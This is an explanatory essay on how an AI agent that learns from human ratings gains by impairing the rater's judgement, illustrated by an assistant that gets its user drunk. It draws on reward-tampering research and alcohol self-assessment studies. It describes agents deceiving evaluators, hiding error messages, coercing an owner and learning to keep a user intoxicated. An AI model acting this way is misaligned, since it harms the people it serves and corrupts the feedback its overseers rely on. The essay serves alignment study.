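# Corrupting a human's feedback channel: when an agent gains by impairing the judgement it learns from

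## What does it mean to corrupt a human's feedback channel?

In value learning, designers build an AI agent that infers what a person wants from data about her, instead of giving it a fixed goal. One widely used kind of data is the assessment, the person's own report of how good her situation is or how good something the agent did was. This approach is vulnerable when the agent can act on the person as well as on the world around her, because it can then raise her assessments either by improving her situation or by impairing her judgement. For example, a drunk person may give a high rating to an evening that is going badly.

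### Why designers learn from assessments

Good goals are hard to write by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. Cleanliness is a familiar idea, but nobody has an objective measure of it to program. If designers use something easy to count instead, the agent may pursue the count. The paper also recounts a case in which an agent learning a boat-racing game scored by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

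More careful programming would only partly help. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, point out that designers do not fully know their own preferences and cannot code all the ones they do know. Even a well-written program evaluates only the agent's sensor data, because it has no direct access to the state of the world.

Having a person judge the results avoids much of this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had non-experts compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour. From those comparisons, their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot locomotion without access to the programmed reward function, and people had to give feedback on only about 0.1% of the agents' interactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation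 and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies have reasons to like user feedback such as a thumbs-up, which costs them nothing, tracks the satisfaction they want anyway, and lets a chatbot adapt to each user. David Silver and Richard Sutton have more recently proposed letting users' reported satisfaction adjust what an agent pursues, a proposal quoted and criticised in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

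Suppose an agent plans evenings for Ana, who rates each one from 0 to 10. Her rating is the assessment. The reward is the number whose total the agent maximises, and in the simplest design it is just her rating. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action, given what it has observed so far. True value is how good the evening was by the standard the designers intend. It is difficult to say what that standard rests on, but the example only requires that true value can differ from Ana's rating.

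Random slips in her ratings average out over many evenings. With corruption, as Everitt and colleagues stress, the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one, so more data of the same kind will not correct the error. If the observed reward is much too high in situations the agent can bring about, the agent has an incentive to bring them about.

### The links of the channel

The feedback channel is the chain of steps between the evening and the number in the assistant's memory. Something happens in the world, Ana observes part of it, she judges what she has observed, she reports a rating, and the assistant records it.

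Everitt and Hutter drew a version of this problem as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A green arrow from the agent's action to the state of the world marks the influence the designers want. Red arrows run from the same action to the human's observation, the human herself and the reward signal. The agent can use any of the red arrows to raise its reward without improving the world.

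Observation fails when the human evaluator gets a misleading view of what the agent is doing. This has happened in practice. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. Nobody programmed the robot to deceive. The evaluators approved of what looked like grasping, and training reinforced it. In episode *33* of the podcast AXRP (2024), the researcher Scott Emmons explains that training on human feedback optimises the reward that people estimate from what they can observe, which can be higher than the true reward. Everitt and Hutter describe a more deliberate variant, in which an agent hacks its supervisor's Facebook feed and inserts stories about how much the agent has improved the world.

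A supervisor's judgement fails when she sees what happened but evaluates it badly. Everitt and Hutter's example is "hedonium", a drug that an intelligent agent invents and supplies to its supervisor without limit. The drug makes people happy and inclined to approve of anything, so the supervisor could watch the agent wreck the house and still press the thumbs-up button. In another example, an AI uses subtle cues to make the supervisor falsely remember that it did a good deed and has not yet been rewarded for it. Everitt and Hutter also classify this as influence on the human, but the fit is a little awkward because she may be evaluating soundly from false beliefs about the past.

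A person's feedback is corrupted when she knows the agent deserves a lower reward but sends a high one anyway. In Everitt and Hutter's report, the owner of a household robot rewards it by remote control. The remote works only with the owner's fingerprint, and the rewards travel over an encrypted channel. Encryption protects the signal but not the person sending it, so the robot leaves the signal alone and coerces the owner. It takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever the reward falls short of the maximum. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if the power drops at its charging outlet.

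Finally, the record can go wrong without any human involvement. A robot that earns reward when someone presses a button on its head finds that banging its head against a wall works just as well. An AI that runs a city and learns what residents want from a web form discovers that it can fill in the form itself as often as it likes, and soon it has approved all its own actions, including filling in the form.

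Apart from the grasping robot, these examples are thought experiments, which Everitt and Hutter label as hypothetical. They show where a channel can break, but not how often an actual agent would find the break or whether it would gain by using it.

### Why the impaired judge is the hard case

Everitt and Hutter's graph places both hedonium and the hostage-taking at one node, the human. This is reasonable from the agent's side, since in both cases a person sends a high reward for a bad state of affairs. But the cases differ for anyone trying to catch the problem, because the owner of the records knows that the thumbs-up is false and would say so if questioned away from the robot.

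The other failures leave similar evidence. A second camera shows the gap between the robot's hand and the object. Comparing a log of the ratings Ana sent with the ratings the assistant recorded reveals a hijacked signal. In each case, some fact in the channel contradicts the final number, and an inspector with enough access can find it.

Now suppose Ana has drunk a bottle and a half of wine. She can see the table, the company and the empty bottles. She sends a high rating because the evening seems wonderful to her, and she would tell a friend the same thing in private. Every device works, and the rating arrives exactly as she typed it. The rating is higher than the evening's true value, but nobody has a separate record of that value; her assessment was supposed to be the evidence for it. We call this judgement corruption, meaning a change in the person's condition that makes her assessments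 inaccurate although she sees the facts and reports sincerely.

Asking her again when she is sober is sensible, and most people would trust that answer. But it differs from her first answer, and preferring it requires the assumption that she judges better when sober. That assumption is easy to make about wine, but choosing which answer to trust is harder when an agent has flattered her, kept her awake or cheered her up. Designers could also forbid the assistant to serve alcohol, but a capable agent could still use any impairment they failed to list.

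The drunken evening is a messier case than the hijacked button because drink changes the evening itself as well as Ana's judgement of it. Some of her pleasure is real and counts towards the evening's true value. Her rating is corrupted only to the extent that it exceeds that value.

### From wireheading to the rater, and the names in use

The oldest name in this area is "wireheading". It comes from experiments published in 1954, in which Olds and Milner placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the rats quickly got addicted to pressing the button that switched it on, and forgot even to eat and sleep. AI researchers borrowed the word for an agent that takes control of its own reward signal, such as a program that finds the variable holding its reward and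 overwrites it. A closely related idea is the "delusion box" (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which an agent builds around itself to control everything it observes. In both cases the agent interferes with its own rewards or observations, and no human rater has to be involved.

In 2017 Everitt and colleagues observed that earlier work had mainly focused on wireheading, and they proposed the broader term "reward corruption" for any case in which the observed reward differs from the true one. The causes they list range from bugs in an evaluation program to a supervisor whom the agent has deceived or improperly influenced. They formalised reward corruption as a corrupt reward MDP, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the gap between the two rewards depends on the state. Everitt and Hutter's graph later added a separate arrow for influence on the human. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*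 (2020) explicitly warns that when an agent maximises a reward function while still learning it from a human, her feedback becomes a target of optimisation. Drugs appear more than once in this literature; the forum post *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, for example, describes an AI that can force heroin on someone. This is in a sense a return to the original wireheading, in which a living brain received artificial pleasure, but now the agent supplies it.

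The newer names overlap, and people do not use them consistently. "Reward corruption" is the broadest, since it describes a result, whatever its cause. "Reward tampering", in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, is narrower and means that the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. The boat circling its lagoon exploited a bad scoring rule without interfering with the scoring, which they call gaming rather than tampering. "Feedback tampering" is a sub-type of reward tampering in which the agent influences how people train or update the reward function. Getting Ana drunk so that her ratings teach the wrong lesson would fit that description well. The paper also mentions a hypothesis from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes".

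The term "user tampering" comes from research on recommender systems. In *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use it for a system that manipulates a user's opinions through its suggestions to increase her long-term engagement. This is similar to Ana's case but not the same, because a user whose opinions have shifted may report her new tastes accurately, and it is debatable whether she is now mistaken about anything.

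Williams and colleagues, who study chatbots that learn from thumbs-up ratings, use "feedback gaming" to mean manipulating and deceiving users to get good ratings. They call a user "gameable" if harmful means can induce her to give positive feedback. Their use of "gaming" therefore covers much of what the 2021 paper would classify as tampering. The glossary of *REALab* (2020), a framework for experiments on tampering, uses the older sense, in which gaming is behaviour that exploits inaccurate feedback to score well without accomplishing the task.

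*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) defines corruption as the difference between the user's true feedback and the feedback the agent observes. On a literal reading, if Ana is drunk and sends a 9, and the assistant receives a 9, the corruption is zero. The definition covers her case only if "true feedback" means what she would have said with her judgement intact, and then someone has to specify what intact judgement is.

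### Ana's evenings

The figures below are hypothetical. The assistant can arrange a quiet dinner or an evening of heavy drinking. Ana rates each evening while it is happening, and rates the following day separately.

| | True value | Ana's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet dinner | 7 | 7 |
| Heavy-drinking evening | 4 | 9 |
| Day after heavy drinking | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary day | 7 | 7 |

Three of the four ratings are accurate. The drinking evening's true value of 4 already includes whatever Ana really enjoyed about it, so the other 5 points in her rating come entirely from corrupted judgement. The corruption is temporary. Her judgement has fully recovered by morning, when she accurately rates the hangover a 3.

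The dinner's true value is 3 points higher than the drinking evening's, but she rates it 2 points lower. The next day she gives an honest 3, but the assistant receives it as a rating of that day, and the 9 she gave the drinking evening stays in the record uncorrected.

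## How does intoxication change a person's assessment of herself?

The example stipulated that Ana overrated her drinking evening by 5 points. Whether real drinkers make similar errors depends a good deal on what they are asked. Suppose the assistant asks Ana how she feels, how well she is doing, and whether she approves of what it has arranged. She might answer 9 each time, but each answer could be wrong for a different reason. Her rating of how she feels is inaccurate only if she does not feel that way. Her rating of her performance is inaccurate if she is doing worse than she thinks, which a bystander can often check. Her approval is inaccurate if she would not give it after weighing the same facts sober.

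### How she feels

The largest set of data on this comes from Mappiness, an iPhone app that beeped users at random moments and asked how happy they felt, on a slider from 0 to 100, and what they had just been doing. *Can alcohol make you happy?* (Baumberg Geiger and MacKerron, 2016) uses about 2 million responses from 31,302 users in Britain. Users reported drinking in 5% of the responses, and their happiness was 10.79 points higher at those moments. Much of that gap has little to do with alcohol, since people often drink while out with friends. The difference shrank to 3.88 points when the researchers compared each person with herself at other times and adjusted for her activity, company, location and the time of day.

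Happy people may also be more likely to drink. To check this, the researchers analysed evening responses, controlling for how happy the same person had been earlier that day. The difference fell only from 3.64 to 3.30 points, so prior mood does not seem to explain it.

The higher report is probably not an error. Happiness after two glasses of wine is still happiness, and a person who reports it sincerely may be exactly right. She would be wrong if drink changed how she used the slider but not how she felt. Self-reports can't show whether that happened, because there is no second measurement of the feeling to compare them with.

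An agent can go wrong if it treats a report of momentary feeling as a judgement of how satisfied a person is with her life. Baumberg Geiger and MacKerron also followed 10,107 people born in Britain in 1970, who rated their satisfaction with life at ages 30, 34 and 42. Changes in how much they drank were not significantly related to changes in their satisfaction. The samples and questions differ from those behind the momentary reports, so the comparison is loose. Still, an agent that learned only from momentary reports would count nearly every drinking session as a gain, even though people in the cohort study did not report being more satisfied with life when they drank more.

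Alcohol does not reliably make people feel good. *Association of cerebellar and pre-motor cortex gray matter density with subjective intoxication* includes ratings from alcohol and placebo sessions. Alcohol raised lively, pleasant feelings from an average of 18.2 to 22.4, but it raised low-energy, unpleasant ones by more, from 2.1 to 7.8. Alcohol can also make people feel worse about something unpleasant ahead. PsyBlog's *What Alcohol Does to Your Mind* describes a 1988 experiment in which people about to speak in public were more nervous if they had been drinking.

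### How well she is doing

Drinkers can judge themselves generously. In *'Beauty is in the eye of the beer holder'*, Bègue, Bushman and colleagues (2012) first surveyed 19 customers in a barroom and found that those who had drunk more thought they were more attractive. The sample was very small, and confident people may simply drink more.

Their second study is much better. It involved 94 people who thought they had come to a taste test. Some drank alcohol and some did not, and half of each group believed they had. Everyone then gave a speech and rated how attractive, bright, original and funny they had been. Those who believed they had drunk alcohol rated themselves higher, but 22 independent judges who watched the recordings saw no matching improvement. This clearly shows inaccurate self-assessment, and the belief alone was enough to produce it. Even if designers forbade Ana's assistant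 to serve alcohol, it could still inflate her view of herself by telling her that the fruit punch was strong.

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a similar blind spot. Young men thought that drinking makes a typical young man less agreeable and less open to experience, but that they themselves stayed just as agreeable and became more open.

A drinker who feels better-looking may be partly right. In *Increased Facial Attractiveness Following Moderate, but not High, Alcohol Consumption* (Van Den Abbeele, Penton-Voak and colleagues, 2015), raters compared two photographs of the same person, one taken sober and one taken after drinking. They preferred the photograph taken after drinking when the person had drunk a low dose, roughly a large glass of wine, but not when the dose was twice that.

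Drunk drivers make a less obvious mistake. They don't think they drive better than when sober, but their confidence hardly falls when their driving gets worse. Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability*, had 17 people drive a simulated highway for about an hour on three separate days, once after a placebo and once after each of two doses of vodka. The higher dose brought average blood alcohol to 0.07%, and the drivers weaved more, with the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane rising from 21.1 to 25.2 cm. Their confidence in their driving fell only from 57.9 out of 100 after the placebo to 54.6. With only 17 drivers whose ratings varied widely, the researchers could easily have missed a modest drop in confidence.

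Other drivers have judged their own impairment more accurately. Garrisson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with slightly more alcohol in their blood recognised that they were driving badly, at least until the experimenters gave them a second task. In *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, participants' sense of their own impairment rose with their measured impairment. But when sleep-deprived participants drank coffee, they felt less impaired even though their driving had deteriorated further.

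One possible reason a drinker's rating of herself fails to fall is that she reacts less to her own mistakes. People normally slow down after an error. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* (Bombeke, Schouppe and colleagues, 2013) compared three groups, 45 people in all, on the Stroop task, in which the meaning of a word can conflict with the colour of its ink. People who had drunk alcohol slowed down less after errors than the control group, and so did people who only believed they had drunk it. *Errors and Action Monitoring* reports that low doses of alcohol also weaken an electrical response in the brain that follows a mistake, even when people make no more mistakes than usual.

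Several other studies found no clear effect of alcohol. In *The Effects of Alcohol Intoxication on Accuracy and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship*, witnesses tried to pick a culprit from a line-up of photographs, and their confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well whether or not they had been drinking. In *Acute alcohol intoxication and alcohol expectancy effects on women's memory*, women were overconfident about their memories in every condition, and alcohol made no clear difference.

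*Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* describes an experiment with the opposite result. People who had drunk alcohol and people who had drunk a placebo both improved their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the participants worried about being impaired and checked their thinking more carefully. If so, believing you are drunk can make you either vainer or more careful, depending on the task.

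### Whether she approves

The best-known account of drunken judgement is alcohol myopia, which the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs set out in 1990. They proposed that alcohol narrows attention, so a drinker responds to whatever is most prominent and neglects the rest. *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* applies the idea to aggression, drink-driving, risky sex and several other behaviours. On this account, Ana approves of another bottle because she is paying attention to the music and the company rather than to tomorrow's headache.

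Unlike the common view that alcohol just removes inhibitions, the theory predicts that a drinker will become more cautious when a warning is the most prominent thing around. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000), in *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use*, tested the two views against each other by asking people about their intentions to take sexual risks. According to PsyBlog's summary of this line of work, drinkers with "AIDS KILLS" stamped on their hands said they would be less likely to take the risk. Myopia would also explain the nervous speakers, who had nothing to distract them from the speech ahead.

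So whether a drinker's approval is too high or too low depends partly on the drug and partly on what she is paying attention to, which the agent may also have arranged.

Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) review their own experiments on how alcohol affects commitment to goals, and give the example of someone who agrees over drinks to perform on stage but never practises once sober. *Alcohol intake leads people to focus on desirability rather than feasibility* describes a related experiment in which participants named an important personal goal. Those who had drunk alcohol thought more about how desirable the goal was, and less about whether they could reach it, than those who had drunk a placebo. If Ana judged her evening this way, she would give too little weight to the downsides.

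Drink may also make people's judgements more favourable in general. *Association of Alcohol Consumption with Perception of Attractiveness in a Naturalistic Environment* reports that some laboratory experiments have found that drinkers rate faces of the opposite sex as more attractive, while others have not. The experiments that found this effect also found it for faces of the same sex and for landscapes, so a drinker might well rate a dinner more highly too.

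This evidence is rather indirect, because committing yourself to a goal is different from approving of what someone has done for you or to you. A direct test would compare the same people's judgements of the same event when drunk and when sober, with the same information both times.

### Which features matter to a learning agent

An agent that maximises assessments gains only from errors that raise them. If wine made Ana gloomy, the assistant would have no reason to pour it, however badly it impaired her. A rating that stays level while things get worse, as with the drivers, also counts as an upward error, because it should have fallen.

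The error also has to be large enough to outweigh the difference between the evenings. Ana's drinking evening is worth 3 points less than the quiet dinner, so the assistant gains only if she overrates it by more than 3. The app users' average gain of 3.88 points out of 100 would be about 0.4 on her scale, and some or all of that was real pleasure. The 5 points in the example therefore look extreme, but the app did not record how much anyone drank, so its average includes people having a single beer. The effect also varied between people and situations. Baumberg Geiger and MacKerron found a gain of 7.3 points among the youngest users and 3.0 among the oldest, with larger gains when people were otherwise waiting or travelling. An agent that knew Ana well could look for the dose and setting that raised her ratings most.

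If Ana knew she was drunk, she could mark her rating down or refuse to give one. But people are poor judges of this, and they seem to get worse as they drink more. *Machine learning prediction of blood alcohol concentration* draws on 443,262 readings from 26,646 owners of a breathalyser that prompts them to guess the result first. The median guess was 0.031 g/dL too low, a large error when many legal driving limits are 0.05 or 0.08, and the underestimate grew at higher levels. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, a review, adds that people tend to overestimate mild intoxication, and that at two or three times the driving limit their sense of how drunk they are levels off while their blood alcohol keeps rising.

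Practice at judging one's own intoxication has limited benefit. Köchling, Geis and colleagues (2021), in *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, gave 90 young adults beer or wine on two days and asked them to say when they had reached the legal limit for driving. On the first day, 39% of those who thought they had just reached it were already over. On the second day the average guess was more accurate, but the proportion over the limit rose to 53%. This may be because people had slightly overestimated their intoxication on average on the first day, and their more accurate guesses on the second removed that margin of safety.

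How drunk a person feels may also depend on the people around her. Moore, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *A rank based social norms model*, breath-tested 1,862 people on nights out and asked 400 of the drinkers to rate how drunk they were from 1 to 10. A person's rank by alcohol level among others of the same sex in the same area predicted the answers. Moving from the most sober to the most drunk in the group added about 3.8 points, and once the researchers took rank into account, alcohol level itself predicted nothing further. Rank and alcohol level had a correlation of 0.95, so it is hard to be confident that the analysis separated them. The comparison groups also consisted largely of strangers in the same part of town. If the finding holds, Ana will feel more sober at a table of heavier drinkers, and an assistant that draws up the guest list can influence how drunk she thinks she is.

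The longer the error lasts, the more ratings it affects. Alcohol wears off within hours, and the example assumes that Ana judges soundly by morning. This is plausible, but *The Impact of Alcohol Hangover on Simulated Driving Performance* notes that researchers have published relatively little on how well people with hangovers judge their own impairment. Ana's rating of 3 for the following day is also harsher than the average experience would suggest. Among the app users, drinking the night before had no detectable effect on happiness, though it left them less awake.

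A sober Ana might correct her rating if the assistant asked her to reconsider it, but she would need to remember the evening. *Health Issues in Postmenopausal Women Who Drink* describes a study in which researchers watched 58 men drink for free in a bar and asked them the next day how much they had drunk. Only 22% gave the right number, while 71% gave too low a number, and the heaviest drinkers made the largest errors. So a person whose judgement has recovered may still lack some of the facts she needs. She may also change her mind without telling anyone. The would-be performer in Sevincer and Oettingen's example stops pursuing the goal, and an agent that had stored her drunken promise as approval would have to notice that she never practised.

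### Drugs that outlast the evening

A drug that causes dependence can also affect judgement when the person is not intoxicated. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* reviews the few studies of how well people with addictions judge their own performance. In one, patients with alcohol use disorder remembered less than healthy people and overestimated how much they would recognise. In another, active cocaine users were worse than healthy people at telling when they had done well on a visual task, even though the experimenters had matched everyone's actual performance. Former users were as good at this as healthy people, which suggests that the damage can heal. But the former users were not the same people as the active users, and perhaps people with better insight into themselves find it easier to quit.

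Dependence can also make a drinker less aware of her impairment while she is drinking. In *The eyes have it*, older adults with alcohol use disorder felt less impaired after alcohol than light drinkers did. The light drinkers' sense of impairment also correlated with a measured impairment in their eye movements, at 0.45. Among those with the disorder, the correlation was 0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance. Findings on the brain's response to errors are mixed. *Advances in Electrophysiological Research* lists weaker responses in people dependent on opiates or cocaine, but one study of alcohol-dependent patients found stronger ones, particularly in patients who also had an anxiety disorder.

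After Ana spends a night drinking wine, the designers still have reason to trust her ratings on the following days. If the assistant made her dependent on a drug, those later ratings could become less reliable too, and waiting until she was sober would no longer be enough. Her ratings would not necessarily rise, though. People in the British cohort who developed drinking problems rated their satisfaction with life 0.18 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.

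## Why would an agent choose to alter her judgement?

If Ana's assistant aims to maximise its total ratings, and she gives higher ratings when drunk, then getting her drunk on wine may be its best plan, depending on what happens to her ratings afterwards. The assistant could choose this plan without any fault or ill will.

### A model with two rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The world is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. Each state carries a reward. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues extend this model by separating the reward a state deserves from the reward the agent receives. A corrupt reward MDP has six parts:

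- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions
- a finite set of possible rewards
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action
- a true reward function, which gives each state the reward it deserves
- a corruption function, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes there.

The agent sees the state and the observed reward, but never the true reward. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The corruption function returns the maximum reward in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in states without corruption. For Ana, it turns a 4 into a 9 on the drinking evening and does not change her other ratings.

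This works only if the state includes Ana's condition. Suppose the state listed only the restaurant, the food and the company. Ana might rate a dinner worth 5 as a 5 when she is sober and an 8 when she is drunk, and no function can return both numbers for the same input. Her condition also carries over from one step to the next, so the wine she drinks at eight affects how she judges the music at nine.

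Once Ana's condition is part of the state, "Ana is drunk" is an outcome the agent can bring about, just like "the robot is in the kitchen". Nothing in the model distinguishes actions that improve the evening from actions that alter Ana's judgement of it.

An assessment-maximising agent picks the policy with the highest expected total of observed rewards. It may know that Ana is drunk. It might even know the corruption function, but it would have no use for that knowledge, because true reward plays no part in its goal. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. An assistant that serves the wine has a regret of 3 for that evening, because the dinner was worth 7 and the drinking 4.

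### One evening and the day after

If only the evening counts, the assistant compares a 9 with a 7 and pours the wine. Suppose it also counts the next day, with a weight g between 0 (the next day doesn't matter) and 1 (it matters as much as the evening).

| Plan | Total of ratings | Total true value |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet dinner, then an ordinary day | 7 + 7g | 7 + 7g |
| Drinking, then a hangover | 9 + 3g | 4 + 3g |
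| Drunk on both days | 9 + 9g | 4 + 4g |

Drinking followed by a hangover beats dinner only if g is below 0.5. At g = 0.9, dinner is worth 13.3 and drinking 11.7. So an assistant with some foresight leaves the bottle closed, but only to avoid getting a 3 the next day.

The agent could also avoid the hangover's 3 by serving more wine at breakfast. Keeping Ana drunk on both days beats dinner at every g, and the lead grows from 2 points to 4 as g rises from 0 to 1. On these figures, the second drunken day is worth a point more to Ana than the hangover it replaces, but she still loses because each day is worth 4 when it could have been worth 7.

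The assistant can gain from keeping Ana drunk even if she eventually sobers up. Suppose it weights all days equally and Ana has one day of hangover, which she rates 3, however long she was drunk. One drunken day and a hangover earn 12 points, against 14 for two sober days. Two drunken days and a hangover earn 21, the same as three sober days. Three drunken days and a hangover have a true value of only 15, but they earn 30, against 28 for four sober days. With a worse hangover, the assistant might have to keep her drunk for longer to gain, but four drunken days would be enough even if she rated the hangover 0, the lowest rating she can give.

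Foresight therefore deters the assistant only if Ana's assessments recover soon enough to count against what it did. In other cases, foresight makes corruption worthwhile. Suppose Ana would honestly rate every day 7, but a drug would make her rate the first day 2, because she hates it, and every later day 9. An assistant that cares only about today's rating would never give it to her. If the assistant instead weights each day g times as much as the day before, with no end date, the drug yields a higher total than honest 7s once g is above 5/7, or about 0.71. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers the related case of systems that can change people's preferences, and suggests that long horizons may create the most worrying incentives.

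The unbroken run of 9s is the least realistic part of this example, at least for alcohol. In the British cohort study, people who developed drinking problems reported slightly lower life satisfaction. The calculation better fits an influence that keeps ratings high for as long as it lasts.

### Lower value means a larger error

Ana's numbers are invented, but part of the result holds for any numbers. Let A be the total assessment a policy receives on average, V its true value, and E the error, so that A = V + E. Let M be the policy with the highest A, and B the policy with the highest V. Suppose M has a lower V than B.

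1. A(M) is at least A(B), because M maximises assessments.
2. V(M) is less than V(B), by assumption.
3. Subtracting, E(M) − E(B) = [A(M) − A(B)] + [V(B) − V(M)], which is greater than zero.

So if maximising Ana's ratings leaves her worse off, the error in those ratings must be larger under the policy the assistant chooses than under the policy that is best for her, by at least as much as she loses. On the single evening, she loses 3 points and the assistant gains 2, which add up to the 5 points of error.

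Only the difference in error between policies affects the assistant's choice. If Ana overrated every evening by 2 points, the assistant would still choose the best one.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games and companies now use for chatbots. In the paper's model, the person giving feedback sees only part of what happens. She forms a belief about the rest and judges accordingly, so standard training favours the behaviour that looks best to her.

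In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install some software and can choose to suppress error messages. When the log contains no message about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, she prefers a log with no message to one with an error, and the agent learns to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues ran this example with a simulated evaluator, and the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

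They split the error into overestimation error, which is how much better things look than they are, and underestimation error, which is how much worse they look. Average overestimation minus average underestimation equals apparent value minus true value, which is E in the argument above. E can therefore grow because the evaluator overestimates more or underestimates less.

If RLHF produces a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, that policy must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both when compared with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy more, and it looks better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates it less but gets less of what she values. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

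Overjustification can occur without Ana drinking any wine. Suppose she distrusts the assistant's taste in restaurants and rates a dinner worth 7 as a 5. The assistant learns to spend part of the meal reading her the reviews. The reading is tedious, which lowers the dinner's worth to 6, but it also reassures her, so she rates the dinner 6. The assistant gains a point and Ana loses one, but her rating is now accurate. A loss of true value alone therefore does not show that an agent has corrupted anyone's judgement.

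Lang and colleagues' result does not quite cover the drinking evening. They assume the evaluator is "stateless", whereas Ana judges differently after each glass. They mention a model by Kausik and colleagues that would suit her better, in which a person's choices depend on a changing internal state, similar to an emotion. Another difference is that their evaluator goes wrong because she can't see everything, while Ana can. Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, tells Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that people's limited ability to reason about what they see was part of his motivation, but that the paper doesn't prove anything precise about it.

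The algebra still applies to Ana, because it compares apparent value with true value and doesn't depend on why they differ. Lang and colleagues also show that RLHF, given unlimited data, favours the policy that looks best, but that result would need a new proof for a judge whose condition changes.

### Her judgement as a means to a rating

The error argument shows that inflated ratings accompany the assistant's choice, but not that they explain it. An agent might serve wine because it goes well with the food, and Ana might happen to get drunk. To say that the assistant alters her judgement to get a better rating, we need the idea of an instrumental goal. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper on reward tampering defines this as an event that the agent can cause and that increases the reward it observes.

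They look for such goals with a causal influence diagram. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for what it maximises, and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows run into a decision from the information the agent has when making it.

In Ana's diagram, one path of arrows runs from the square "what to arrange" through the circle "the evening" to the diamond "rating". The designers intended this path. A second path runs from the same square to the same diamond through the circle "her judgement".

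*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) proves that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to what the agent maximises. The paper's definition of this incentive uses a thought experiment that isolates one route from decision to reward. If the drinking evening stayed exactly as it was, but Ana had the judgement she would have had at the quiet dinner, she would rate the evening 4 instead of 9. The assistant's effect on her judgement therefore contributes to its reward, so the assistant has an incentive to control her judgement.

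Suppose instead that a sober friend at the next table supplied the rating. The wine might still impair Ana's judgement, but only as a side effect, since no arrow would run from her judgement to the rating. If the assistant could send drinks to the friend's table, however, the friend's judgement would be on the path to the rating.

The same analysis applies to a system that recommends posts to get clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on, so her opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest that such a system might get more clicks by stirring up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

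A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it can't prove that one is present. If no path runs from the decision through Ana's judgement to the rating, the assistant cannot gain by altering her judgement. A path shows only that it might. The diagram would have the same arrows if wine made Ana gloomy and she marked every evening down, or if she typed 7 whatever her condition, though the assistant would gain nothing by getting her drunk in either case.

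Everitt, Carey and colleagues also prove that any diagram with such a path can be filled in with numbers that create the incentive, so no test that uses the arrows alone can be sharper. The numbers in a particular case may still not create the incentive, and the arrows don't show how strong an incentive is.

Reliably ruling out a goal also requires an accurate diagram. A designer who forbids the assistant to serve alcohol might delete the arrow from its decision to Ana's judgement, but the arrow belongs there if the assistant could still lie to her about the punch.

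### Learning to pour without a plan

The assistant doesn't have to understand any of this. Tabular Q-learning, a simple algorithm, stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. Everitt and colleagues note that in the limit it converges on the behaviour of an agent that maximises observed reward.

Suppose the assistant uses this method, counts only the evening, and moves its estimate halfway towards each new rating. Both estimates start at 0. Three quiet dinners bring the estimate for dinner to about 6.1, and three drinking evenings bring the estimate for drinking to about 7.9. The assistant now serves wine whenever it picks the action with the higher estimate. It has stored only these two numbers, and neither represents Ana's judgement, the true value of her evening, or an intention to mislead her.

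If the next day's ratings count too, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the following state to each rating. Once the assistant has tried serving wine at breakfast and received another 9, its estimate for a morning when Ana is still drunk goes up. That raises its estimate for getting her drunk the night before. The assistant can learn to keep her drunk from one day to the next this way, without planning to.

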